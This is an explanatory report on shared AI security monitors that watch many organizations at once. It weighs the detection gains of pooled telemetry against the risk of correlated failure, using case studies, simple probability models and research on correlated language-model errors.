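# Centralized AI monitoring of many organizations as a single point of failure

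## What a shared AI monitor sees and what it can do

A shared monitor is a defensive computer system, run largely by artificial intelligence (AI), that receives records of activity from many organizations and checks them centrally for attacks. These records, called *telemetry*, include logins, programs run, network connections and payments. The organizations, called the monitor's *members*, include companies, banks, hospitals and government agencies. Many shared monitors also respond to suspected attacks by remotely disconnecting a member's machine from the network or locking an account.

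Members join because the monitor can use what it learns from an attack on one of them to protect the rest. But sharing a monitor can also create a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure is enough, by itself, to bring down everything that depends on it, such as a town's only water main. Whether a shared monitor is a single point of failure depends on what it can see, what it can do without anyone's approval, and what other defenses its members keep.

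### One attack, followed through the system

Microsoft has published the timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team that uses Microsoft Defender, a commercial security platform. A QNET employee opened a malicious file, which launched mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often use because security software tends to trust it. Mshta.exe then fetched more code from an address the attacker controlled, and that code ran at 09:23:20.

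Defender relies on telemetry from an *endpoint agent*, a small program on each laptop, desktop or server that records what runs there and reports it to the supplier's cloud service. Two detection engines raised alerts within the same second, one because of a suspicious command and the other because the activity as a whole resembled a real attack. Over the next 102 seconds, the system correlated the alerts, found no sign that the attacker had moved to other machines, and chose a response. It began to isolate the computer at 09:25:16, and twelve seconds later the computer could reach only Defender's management service.

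Isolating a machine, blocking a file and locking an account are all *containment actions*, steps that the monitor takes against a suspected threat. The isolation was complete 128 seconds after the first alert, and nobody at QNET approved any of the steps. The case shows how far a supplier's system can reach into a customer's network, but Microsoft picked it to advertise the feature, so it is not evidence of how often isolation goes this well. Automatic isolation covers only workstations and expires after a time, and the customer's staff can release the machine.

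The supplier also sends its members' machines *detection content*, meaning the rules, signatures (fingerprints of known malicious files) and model updates that detection engines need. In 2023, Microsoft extended a Defender feature that, by its description, responds to an attack caught on one device by protecting all the other devices in the same organization. Detection content does the same between organizations. If an address served malicious code at one member, the supplier can send every other member a rule that blocks it, and most of them will never hear of the original attack. A faulty rule reaches members the same way, and they seldom review these updates one by one.

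Microsoft states that Defender isolates a device only on verdicts that meet a threshold of 99% precision. This means that of every 100 devices it isolates, about 99 are under attack. The other is a *false positive*, a case where the monitor judged legitimate activity to be an attack. Precision doesn't count *misses*, attacks that the monitor judged to be legitimate. It also depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all events that are attacks. If one event in a million is an attack, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in ten thousand will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one, so 99% precision is a demanding standard. But it is an average and doesn't show whether the wrong isolations happen one at a time or all at once.

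### Security operations centers and their AI agents

Most large organizations have a *security operations center*, a team that watches the network and decides what to do about alerts. Its central tool is a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers records from endpoint agents, firewalls, mail servers and login services into one searchable place. Analysts review each alert to decide whether it is an intrusion, and most turn out to be harmless. Round-the-clock coverage is expensive, and it is among the functions that centers most often hand to outside firms, according to Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organization. An outside firm that watches many clients with one set of tools is a shared monitor.

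The centers have adopted language models faster than they have reorganized around them. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The newer tools are *agents*, language models that can call other software, look at the result, and decide what to look up next.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest independent view of a shared AI monitor at work. The researchers spent about fourteen months in the security operations center of a large university, where two of them worked shifts as analysts, and built an agent to do the tedious part of the job. Given an alert, the agent checks whether the outside address has a bad reputation, finds the internal machine that contacted it, works out who owns that machine, and drafts a report. It can read the center's systems but cannot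 change them, so a failed run only wastes an investigation. Analysts decided every case. Over the last four months they reused the agent's output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. The researchers credit this to evidence that analysts could check quickly. But they ran no controlled comparison, so some of the reuse may have come from analysts who had stopped checking.

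### What happens without human approval

Commercial products go further than the university's agent. In its setup guide, Microsoft recommends full automation, in which Defender responds to threats without waiting for human approval. Automatic containment also runs without manual approval at the next level down, "Semi", though a buyer might take that name to mean that a person approves each step. To exempt a group of machines, a customer has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of devices. Language-model agents are starting to get similar powers. One that contains account takeovers by itself went on general sale in July 2026, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

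In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that only 7% of those who use AI for security say they run it with very little oversight, while 39% of practitioners list automated incident response among their uses. Part of the gap probably exists because an automated response can still require human approval. Some customers on a supplier's recommended settings may also not think of themselves as running an autonomous system. It is more worrying that only 25% of respondents track the share of real threats that their AI catches, and only 17% formally track its false-positive rate, even though AI guidance had misled about two-thirds of them at least once in the previous year.

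Researchers have mostly not endorsed full autonomy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature review, concludes that the evidence does not yet support it in security-critical operations. However, few prototypes include human oversight. Among the systems surveyed in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), 5% have a person inside the workflow as a reviewer or approver, and 8% have one supervising from outside it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a prototype whose agent may take reversible containment steps once a second agent has checked them, while irreversible changes to the network wait for a human. There is also a financial incentive to reduce review. The cost model in *From Hype to ROI* (2026) implies that most configurations pay for themselves only when the language model is accurate enough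 that analysts need not recheck all its work.

As of late 2026, isolating a workstation or locking an account without approval is an ordinary product feature, but the case for letting an AI system take larger steps alone is still unproven.

### Other forms of shared monitor

In a commercial platform like Defender, telemetry, detection content and containment all pass through one supplier. The US government has a looser arrangement for its own agencies. Through the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gets a central view of security data from across the civilian agencies, and it is building a log-collection service for them to share, according to Federal News Network's *The cyber strategy for America* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wants the program to extend further into cloud systems and respond faster to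 automated threats. CISA can order an agency to act, but the agency's own staff carry out the order, so a central mistake has to pass through people before it takes effect.

Sector information-sharing centers have even less control over their members. Health-ISAC, the one for health care, passes warnings among hospitals, drug makers and insurers. Members choose what to report and whether to load the center's list of malicious addresses into their own defenses. The center cannot isolate anyone's computer, but a bad entry on its list can still spread because many members load such lists automatically.

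Five Dutch banks founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands in 2020 to look for money laundering in their combined payment data, with customers' identities disguised. A launderer who splits a sum across several banks can look innocent to each of them, and the chain appears only in the combined records. Transaction Monitoring Netherlands sent alerts back to the banks, and each bank investigated its own customers. A false positive meant an inquiry into a business, which is serious for the business but does harm more slowly than a severed network connection.

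### How many organizations one supplier serves

Suppliers' customer counts give a rough sense of *reach*, the number of members that a single fault or break-in can affect. The security company Sophos says that it has 625,000 customer organizations and that its AI resolves 52% of cases from start to finish, according to BriefGlance's *The AI Defense Grid* (2026). These figures cover only one supplier. Even a national market share would be of limited use to a regulator, who needs to know how many of the hospitals in one region, or of the banks that clear payments for one another, have the same monitor. A customer count is also an upper limit on reach, since not every customer runs the same product with the same settings.

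Concentration can also occur in the underlying AI models, because two hospitals can buy from rival suppliers and still depend on the same model. When Bromiley asked which AI tools organizations used for cybersecurity, 53% named Microsoft Copilot, 42% ChatGPT and 37% Google's security tools, with more than one answer allowed.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

Organizations are under growing pressure to join shared AI monitors. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, names hospitals among the services at risk. Its signatories ask governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local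 governments capable defensive AI "through trusted security providers and partners". They ask security companies to share threat intelligence and to judge progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether fixes work. None of these measures counts the legitimate work that a mistaken containment stops. The number of signatories later passed 150, and according to TechInformed they include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell this kind of monitoring. Their commercial interest is no reason to doubt the threat, but it is a reason to examine the remedy closely, because a hospital with no security staff that accepts the offer will join a shared monitor.

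CISA published its own plan, "CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail", two months later. The plan commits the agency to leading national cyber defense, protecting critical infrastructure and building the ability to withstand attacks. CISA is to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days, make changes over the following 180 days, and report on progress after a year (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). Critics said budget cuts have left it short of staff for this work. The agency intends to connect capabilities across government, industry and foreign partners and to invest in tools for real-time decisions and alerts (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*). Its previous plan already aimed to combine its own sensors with commercial data and share the results in real time. The new plan barely mentions AI but promises guidance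 on dependence on third parties (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*), a category that includes shared monitors.

### Two hundred hospitals

In a hypothetical case, 200 independent hospitals send their telemetry to one shared monitor. Each has about 1,000 computers and a few security staff, who go home at night. The monitor is allowed to isolate a computer or lock an account without approval, and its detection content goes to all 200,000 computers.

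The monitor can fail the hospitals in four ways. It can miss an attack. If its models fail to detect a new kind of ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files for extortion), they can miss it at all 200 hospitals, and an attacker who gets through at one can try the next. It can also block legitimate software, for instance by classifying an update to a widely used laboratory program as malware and isolating laboratory computers wherever the update arrives. It can stop working, or crash the machines it runs on, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did to about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Finally, an intruder can take it over and use its power to lock accounts and cut off machines.

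Precautions against one of these problems may not help with another. In a *staged rollout*, the supplier sends an update to a small group first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This can catch a crash early, but it will not reveal a blind spot that nobody has exploited yet. Hospitals also have to choose what happens when the monitor is unavailable. A *fail-open* system lets activity continue without protection, while a *fail-closed* system stops it, so nurses may lose access to patient records when a remote data center goes down.

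The monitor can therefore be a single point of failure for a hospital when it fails in one way but not when it fails in another. A hospital with its own analysts and well-tested backups might cope if the monitor misses an attack, but it can do much less about an isolation order that its staff cannot override.

All of this is worse when it happens everywhere at once. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that tend to occur at many members together because they share a cause. They are the main worry in a *monoculture*, a population whose members are so alike that one threat or fault can affect them all. Suppose each of the 200 hospitals loses its computers for one day a year. Ambulances can drive to the next hospital if the days are scattered, but not if every hospital is down on the same day. The average is 200 hospital-days a year in both cases, but the *tail loss*, the loss in the rare worst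 cases, is far larger when the outages coincide.

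## Estimating what pooled data adds to detection

The 200 hospitals accept the risk of failing together because they expect a shared monitor to catch more attacks. Pooling their telemetry could improve detection in several ways, and each needs its own estimate.

When members pool their data, an attack on one can be used to warn the others before it reaches them. Pooling can also reveal signals too weak to notice at any one member. Suppose each of 200 hospitals normally has about 100 failed logins a night, give or take 10, and an attacker adds five at each. A count of 105 would not stand out at any one hospital. Across all 200, the normal total is 20,000, give or take about 141, because random variation grows only with the square root of the number of hospitals. The attacker's extra 1,000 is about seven times that variation. This assumes that the hospitals' numbers vary independently. If a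 software update makes logins fail everywhere on the same night, the total jumps without any attacker.

Pooling data makes rare attacks common enough to learn from. An attack that hits each hospital once every fifty years on average hits a group of 200 about four times a year. Small members also get expert attention that they couldn't pay for alone. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 full-time staff working 40 hours each, so 200 hospitals doing this separately would need about 840 people.

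### The early-warning model

Suppose a criminal group attacks the hospitals one after another with the same method, and each hospital alone has a probability *p* = 0.2 of noticing in time to stop it. If the hospitals share no information, the group breaches 0.8 × 200 = 160 of them on average.

Now suppose the first hospital to notice warns the others, and the warning protects them completely. The group breaches only the hospitals that it reaches before that first detection. The probability that it breaches at least one is 1 − *p*, the probability that it breaches at least two is (1 − *p*)², and so on. The sum of these probabilities is the average number of breaches:

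(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)³ + … = (1 − *p*)/*p* = 0.8/0.2 = 4

The sum actually stops after 200 terms, but the difference is negligible. The average with sharing hardly depends on the size of the group. With 2,000 hospitals, sharing would cut the average from 1,600 breaches to about four, the same as with 200. Better detection without sharing helps far less. Doubling every hospital's chance of noticing to 0.4 would still leave an average of 120 breaches among 200 hospitals.

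The model overstates the benefit of sharing because its warning is instant and perfect. If the group attacks *d* more hospitals before the warning takes effect, it breaches 0.8*d* of them on average, for a total of 4 + 0.8*d*. The group may also change its methods between victims, so that the warning stops only some later attempts, or it can attack many hospitals at once, before anyone has time to send a warning.

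| How the attack and the warning proceed | Average breaches among 200 hospitals |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 160 |
| One hospital at a time, instant and complete warning | 4 |
| Ten hospitals a day, warning takes one day | 12 |
| Ten hospitals a day, warning takes ten days | 84 |
| One at a time, instant warning that stops half of later attempts | 82 |
| Waves of 50, complete warning between waves | 40 |
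| All 200 at once | 160 |

An attacker who knows that the hospitals share warnings has a reason to attack them at the same time. The model also assumes that each hospital's chance of noticing is independent of the others', which is false if they have the same blind spot.

### How fast warnings travel

Delays between security companies can be long enough to matter. *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026) traced them with a harmless test program. When a company ran the program to analyze it, the program sent details of the computer to the researchers' server and added them to a new copy of itself, so each copy carried a record of the companies it had passed through.

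The researchers sent the program to 30 vendors, which typically first ran it within about five minutes. Galloway and colleagues reported that blocking the program's web address took between one hour and ten days. Of the nine antivirus companies tested, five took in data from sharing platforms, but only one passed any on. When several companies report the same threat, they may therefore be repeating a single observation.

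If the criminals attack ten hospitals a day, the average is a little over four breaches with a one-hour delay and 84 with a ten-day delay. A shared monitor with control over its members' detection content can skip the handovers between companies, which is an advantage of centralizing, but it still has to recognize the first attack.

### Collaborative blocklists

Researchers have tested sharing most directly on blocklists, which are lists of internet addresses that an organization treats with suspicion. Much of their data comes from DShield, a service that collects firewall logs volunteered by organizations. Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2015), in *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, used two months of logs from 188,522 organizations to test predictions of future attackers. Sharing improved prediction by up to 105%, even when only 1% of possible partners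 worked together, and it reduced false positives. Partners who shared only the attacks they had in common did almost as well as those who shared everything.

A later experiment, also involving De Cristofaro, was less encouraging. In *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018) rebuilt that method and compared it with a centralized system that pools every organization's logs. Using two weeks of logs from 70 organizations in May 2015, they trained each system on five days of data and had it predict which addresses would attack each organization on the sixth.

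The centralized system made nearly twice as many correct predictions as organizations that used only their own logs. But false positives rose 5- to 50-fold, and most when the system grouped many organizations together. Pooling did worse than working alone on the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of actual attackers that a system catches) into a number between 0 and 1. The centralized system scored at most 0.14, while organizations working alone scored 0.26. Sharing between selected pairs of organizations added only about 13% more correct predictions, with a similar rise in false positives.

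Melis and colleagues then tested a compromise in which a coordinator groups similar organizations without seeing their logs, and the members of each group share only the attacks they have in common. The best F1 score was 0.30, hardly above what organizations achieved alone. In one of the two setups that reached this score, correct predictions rose by 27% and false positives by 33%.

These experiments probably overstate the false positives, since an address that was inactive on the test day may still belong to an attacker. The logs are also more than eleven years old, and the prediction method was a simple weighted average of recent activity, so a current model would likely do better. But an address that attacks one hospital may still be irrelevant to another, so a monitor that sends every warning to every member will also send irrelevant ones.

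Later work suggests that sharing adds most when the threat is new. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a volunteer community of more than 4,000 members pooled suspicious web domains. *Helping hands* (2022), by Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, reports that existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of the domains on the community's full list but only 25.1% of those related to the pandemic. Some of the domains not covered may have been harmless, so the difference is a more reliable measure of how much was new than of how much was useful.

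### How little threat feeds overlap

Security companies also sell threat-intelligence feeds, which list *indicators* such as attackers' addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files. Combining two companies' feeds adds little if they list the same indicators. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two market leaders from 2013 to 2018. For 22 groups of attackers that both companies claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both companies listed an indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average.

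This could mean that the companies watch different places, in which case pooling would add a lot, or that each sees only a small part of what is there. Ecologists estimate fish populations from the overlap between two catches, and their method gives an estimate here. In late 2018 the second company's feed included 13% of the first company's indicators, while the first company's included 1.3% of the second's. If the two had collected independently, the second would have found about 13% of all indicators and the first about 1.3%, so pooling both feeds would still miss about 86%. The estimate is rough, because it depends on only 44 shared indicators and the companies did not sample the same customers. It does suggest that pooling two partial feeds can double the number of indicators a defender has and still miss most of them.

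Price is a simpler argument for sharing. Bouwman and colleagues found that leading vendors charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. If the vendor allowed it, 200 hospitals could split that cost and each pay $500 to $3,250 a year.

Those measurements are several years old, but recent ones also find little overlap. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that extracts indicators from social media posts in many languages. Over 31 days, each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the system's indicators. Of the 1,126 that matched, the system found 18.7% before the feeds did. Again, some of the unmatched indicators may be mistakes.

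Defenders may not need to follow dozens of sources, even if those sources share few indicators. Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, collected 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024, including 14 on health care, and 12 comparison cases in which a serious vulnerability became public but no reported attack followed. Research published by leading security companies covered 77.8% of the attacks, and adding one more class of public source raised coverage to 92.6%.

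The two results are consistent because this study counted a published report naming the attacker or the malware family as coverage, even if the report listed none of the addresses used. But 92.6% is too high as a measure of early warning, because the researchers included only attacks with at least one public signal on or before the attack date and also counted later signals as coverage. Their "vendor research" class is also a kind of pool, since it combines the work of many companies.

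Some public sources were also little help in telling attacks from other events. The main US vulnerability database had entries for 11 of the 12 comparison cases but only 11 of the 54 attacks, so a monitor that treated every entry as a warning would raise many false alarms.

### Pooled payments and money laundering

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has tested pooling data to detect suspicious payment patterns that cross institutions. Its Innovation Hub finished the first phase of this work, Project Aurora, in 2023. Aurora showed that analyzing payments as a network is promising. The Hub concluded that real-world trials had to come next, and that legal, data protection and operational problems stood in the way.

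Project Hertha, which the Hub ran with the Bank of England, followed in June 2025. Because no suitable real data existed, the team simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year, and planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types among them. Each simulated bank saw everything about its own customers. The payment system saw every transfer between banks, but only the time, amount, purpose, and disguised identifiers for the sender and receiver. Every detector could flag 1% of accounts, which was also the share that took part in laundering.

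According to BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, the banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system alone found 39%. When the banks fed the payment system's risk scores into their own models, they found 49%. On three types of scheme the models had never seen, the share the banks found rose from 33% to 41%. The scores helped most with schemes that spread money through many accounts at different banks, doubling detection accuracy for some of them. For other schemes, the scores helped little or made detection worse.

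The report calls the overall improvement "material, but small", which seems fair. Even with pooling, about half of the flagged accounts were innocent. The result also depended on how the banks used the central score. Average precision, a measure that combines catches and false alarms, fell by 10% when banks replaced their own judgment with the central score, but rose by 12% when they learned from past cases when to trust it. A member that keeps its own detection can therefore gain from a central view even if that view is worse than its own.

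Hertha also gives the clearest measurement of how much a detector gains from known cases. Models trained on confirmed laundering found 39% of illicit accounts, while models that only looked for unusual behavior found 6%. This supports pooling rare cases, but a real system would have trouble getting good examples. Europol estimates that countries recover less than 2% of illicit funds, so confirmed cases are few and limited to the kinds somebody already knows how to catch. The simulation, by contrast, had perfect labels, criminals designed by human experts, and no business accounts.

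### The AOMEI case

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program that regularly fetches promotional pop-ups from its maker's servers. Intruders altered files on those servers several times between April and July 2026, for five to ten minutes at a time, according to Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026). Any copy of the program that checked in during those minutes downloaded and ran malware that gave the intruders remote control. The intruders then restored the original files, so anyone who inspected them later would find nothing wrong.

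In one window, from 05:40 to 05:50 UTC on May 28, an endpoint agent from the software company ManageEngine recorded AOMEI Backupper installing a remote-administration tool on a customer's computer. The agent recorded the same sequence at a second customer in another country. In *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (2026), Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram of ManageEngine write that the two organizations had no infrastructure, administrators or supplier relationship in common. One of the organizations raised the matter on June 7. By then the installer had deleted itself, and VirusTotal, a large public collection of malware, had no record of it, so the researchers had to reconstruct the attack from the telemetry.

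A company watching only one of these customers could easily have treated the episode as a local break-in. Matching sequences at two unrelated organizations made the backup software the likely cause, and the telemetry showed when the tampering happened. AOMEI couldn't find the cause after ManageEngine first warned it in June, and the intruders struck at least twice more. Martin and Greig (2026) reported in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* that AOMEI found traces in its server logs only after ManageEngine gave it the exact time of the tampering.

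So the shared telemetry helped to explain the campaign but did not stop it in time. Within each window, the attack reached everyone who checked in, all at nearly the same moment, as in the last row of the table, so a warning would have come too late. Sharing could have helped only between windows. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists the next two confirmed windows as July 16 and July 20, so defenders had seven weeks between the first window and the second. Google found affected organizations in 11 countries and thinks the true number is higher.

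### EINSTEIN

Central collection can achieve little when sensors are set to detect the wrong things, as the US government's EINSTEIN sensor network shows. The government began deploying it in 2003 to monitor traffic between civilian agencies and the internet. The first version recorded which computers connected to which, and later versions compared traffic with signatures of known attacks and blocked some matches.

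In 2016 the Government Accountability Office tested EINSTEIN's signatures against 489 known vulnerabilities in common programs such as Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office. The signatures gave some coverage for 29 of them, about 6%. EINSTEIN also did not look for departures from an agency's normal traffic, so an attack with no known signature could pass every sensor undetected.

That happened in 2020, when intruders entered nine federal agencies, in most cases through a tampered update to SolarWinds network-management software. EINSTEIN did not detect them. That December, about nine months after the tampered updates began to go out, the security company FireEye uncovered the campaign while investigating a theft from its own network. Once FireEye had published indicators, CISA could search EINSTEIN's stored records for agencies that had contacted the intruders' servers.

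The early-warning model gives the same result. If each hospital's chance of noticing is 0.001 instead of 0.2, the attackers breach about 181 of the 200 even with instant and perfect sharing. Pooling multiplies existing detection ability, so it can't make up for having almost none. EINSTEIN is a poor stand-in for a current AI monitor, which sees what programs do inside each computer and can flag unfamiliar behavior. ManageEngine had records of what programs did on the AOMEI victims' computers, but EINSTEIN had no such records because it watched from the network's edge.

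### Raw data or shared alerts

Members can get some of these gains without sharing their raw telemetry. Early warning needs only the alert (an address, a file fingerprint or a description of the method), provided that it arrives quickly and members act on it. Security companies already trade indicators this way through the Cyber Threat Alliance. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026), by the vice president for threat analysis at Trinity Cyber, reports that the company, an Alliance member, contributes several thousand indicators a week. It adds that recipients still have to judge what the evidence shows. The blocklist experiments also suggest that limited sharing can work, since sharing only common attacks gave a better balance of detections and false alarms than pooling all the logs.

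Experts need access to a member's records only during an investigation, so they don't need a permanent central copy. Learning from rare attacks requires detailed records of the confirmed cases and enough records of ordinary activity for comparison. The 200 hospitals could pool records of the few attacks they suffer each year and keep most of their daily logs on their own systems.

Weak signals are a harder case. In the failed-login example, a nightly count from each hospital would be enough, but only because someone had already decided to count failed logins. Nobody knew in advance to look for a backup program launching a remote-administration tool. Answering questions that arise only afterwards requires detailed records, though each hospital could keep its own and search them at the monitor's request. A central copy would preserve the evidence if a hospital deleted its logs after a week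 or an intruder erased them.

The case for central data is strongest when the evidence lies in links between members, like the laundering chains that the five Dutch banks looked for in their combined payments. But even in Project Hertha, the central operator never received the banks' customer files. It used disguised payment records that the payment system already held and sent back a risk score for each account.

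## Estimating how far members' errors coincide

The early-warning model assumes that hospitals notice attacks independently, which no longer holds once a shared monitor makes the judgment for all 200. The monitor may be right more often than the hospitals' own staff, and so lower the average number of errors, yet still make it far more likely that every hospital errs at once.

### The same average with a wider spread

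Suppose that on a given occasion, such as the arrival of a new kind of malicious email, each of *N* hospitals has a probability *p* of misjudging it. The average number in error is *Np*, however the errors are related. With *N* = 200 and *p* = 0.05, it is always 10. The variance, which measures the spread around that average, does depend on how the errors are related:

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

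Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two hospitals. It is 0 when an error at one hospital gives no information about errors at the other, and 1 when the two always err together. Each hospital contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, for a total of *Np*(1 − *p*). Each also has *N* − 1 partners, and every partner adds *ρp*(1 − *p*). With 199 partners per hospital, the partners' terms add up to more than the hospital's own once *ρ* exceeds about 0.005.

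The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average.

| Correlation *ρ* | Average in error | Standard deviation | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 31 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 | 1 |

At *ρ* = 1, the number of members in error is 0 on 19 occasions out of 20 and 200 on the other, so it never equals its average of 10.

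A more accurate detector can produce a worse disaster. Suppose 200 hospitals share a monitor that errs on 3% of occasions, while their own detectors would each err on 5%. The shared monitor lowers the average number of hospitals in error from 10 to 6. But if its errors coincide completely across hospitals, all 200 err together on 3% of occasions. With independent local detectors, the chance that even 25 err together is below one in 10,000.

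The last column of the table gives the *effective number* of independent members, *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*], which is the number of fully independent hospitals whose average error rate would vary as much as that of the 200 correlated ones. It cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.1 it is at most ten, however large the group.

The variance and the effective number don't determine the chance that everyone errs together. Suppose two suppliers each serve 100 hospitals. Each supplier errs on 5% of occasions, always at all of its hospitals, and the two err independently. Now suppose a single supplier serves all 200 hospitals. A common fault affects all of them on 2.6% of occasions, and on the other occasions each hospital errs independently with a probability of 2.5%. In both cases, the average number of errors per occasion is about 10, the standard deviation is about 31 and the average correlation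 is about 0.5. Yet all 200 hospitals err together about once in 400 occasions with two suppliers and about once in 39 with one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more detectors, no statistic built from pairwise correlations can determine how often all of them fail. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 language models that Chen tested failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to their correlations predicted that this would happen on 2.1% of problems. Estimating the chance of a joint failure therefore requires counting joint failures.

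### A blind spot shared by every member

With a 0.2 chance of noticing at each hospital and instant warnings, the criminals in the early-warning model breach four hospitals on average. Now suppose the shared monitor has replaced the hospitals' own detection. It does as well as they did on most campaigns, but there is a 5% chance that the attackers' method is one it cannot recognize at any member. In that case no warning ever goes out, and the average becomes

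0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 200 = 13.8

All 200 hospitals fall in one campaign out of twenty. With independent local detection, the chance that none of the 200 notices is 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

Even so, 13.8 is far below the 160 breaches the hospitals would suffer if they shared nothing. The damage comes from giving up local detection, and a better monitor may not make up for it. If the monitor stopped every other campaign before any breach, the blind spot would still cause 10 breaches on average, and the chance of a blind spot would have to be 2% or less to match the original four.

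Weak local detection recovers much of the loss. Suppose each hospital keeps a 0.02 chance of noticing a campaign the monitor misses, a tenth of its old chance, and can still warn the others. Such a campaign then breaches about 48 hospitals instead of 200, and the overall average falls to 6.2. This works only if local detection doesn't share the monitor's blind spot, and it probably does if the hospital's remaining tools come from the monitor's supplier.

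A good track record is weak evidence that a monitor lacks this kind of fault. A monitor with a 5% chance of being blind to any given campaign has a 36% chance of no such failure in twenty campaigns, and over that period it would look as good as the independent detectors it replaced.

### Whether different suppliers' models err independently

A hospital could add a detector from a second supplier, but this helps less the more often both detectors miss the same attacks. The best measurements of shared errors come from language models answering exam questions, making forecasts or rating text, so they are only indirect evidence about security products.

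Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A hospital that buys the two most accurate products may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

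Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes three models equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. The model whose errors were least correlated with a leading model's (0.07) was much weaker, and a weak detector is a less useful backup because it misses more on its own.

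The figure for forecasting is higher still. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites from earlier research on human forecasters. The models are several generations old, and the method inflates the figure. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, so an event that surprised everyone pushed all three errors the same way. This would produce some correlation even between careful forecasters working independently.

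The same doubt applies to the whole field. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that a claim of excessive agreement means little until the analyst says how much agreement to expect from independent models. Earlier researchers mostly accounted for each model's accuracy. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed two leaderboards and also accounted for each question's difficulty, since even independent models tend to miss the same hard questions. Most of the apparent correlations shrank, and some turned slightly negative.

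But a question counts as hard if many of the models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the analysis will attribute it to the questions. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation nearly vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. On one leaderboard, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all alike. On the other, the models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was real.

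Hossain and colleagues tried such a correction. They used a group of smaller models to estimate how hard each pair was, and correcting for this hardly changed the correlation among the leading models. This is only partly reassuring, because questions that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for the leading models.

If both of a hospital's detectors miss an attack, the loss is the same whether the attack was hard for any detector to catch or the two suppliers trained on the same data. But the cause affects which remedy will work. If every detector would struggle with the attack, replacing one supplier with another will do little, and the money would be better spent on backups or on a different kind of evidence. If the suppliers share a component, switching to one without it may help.

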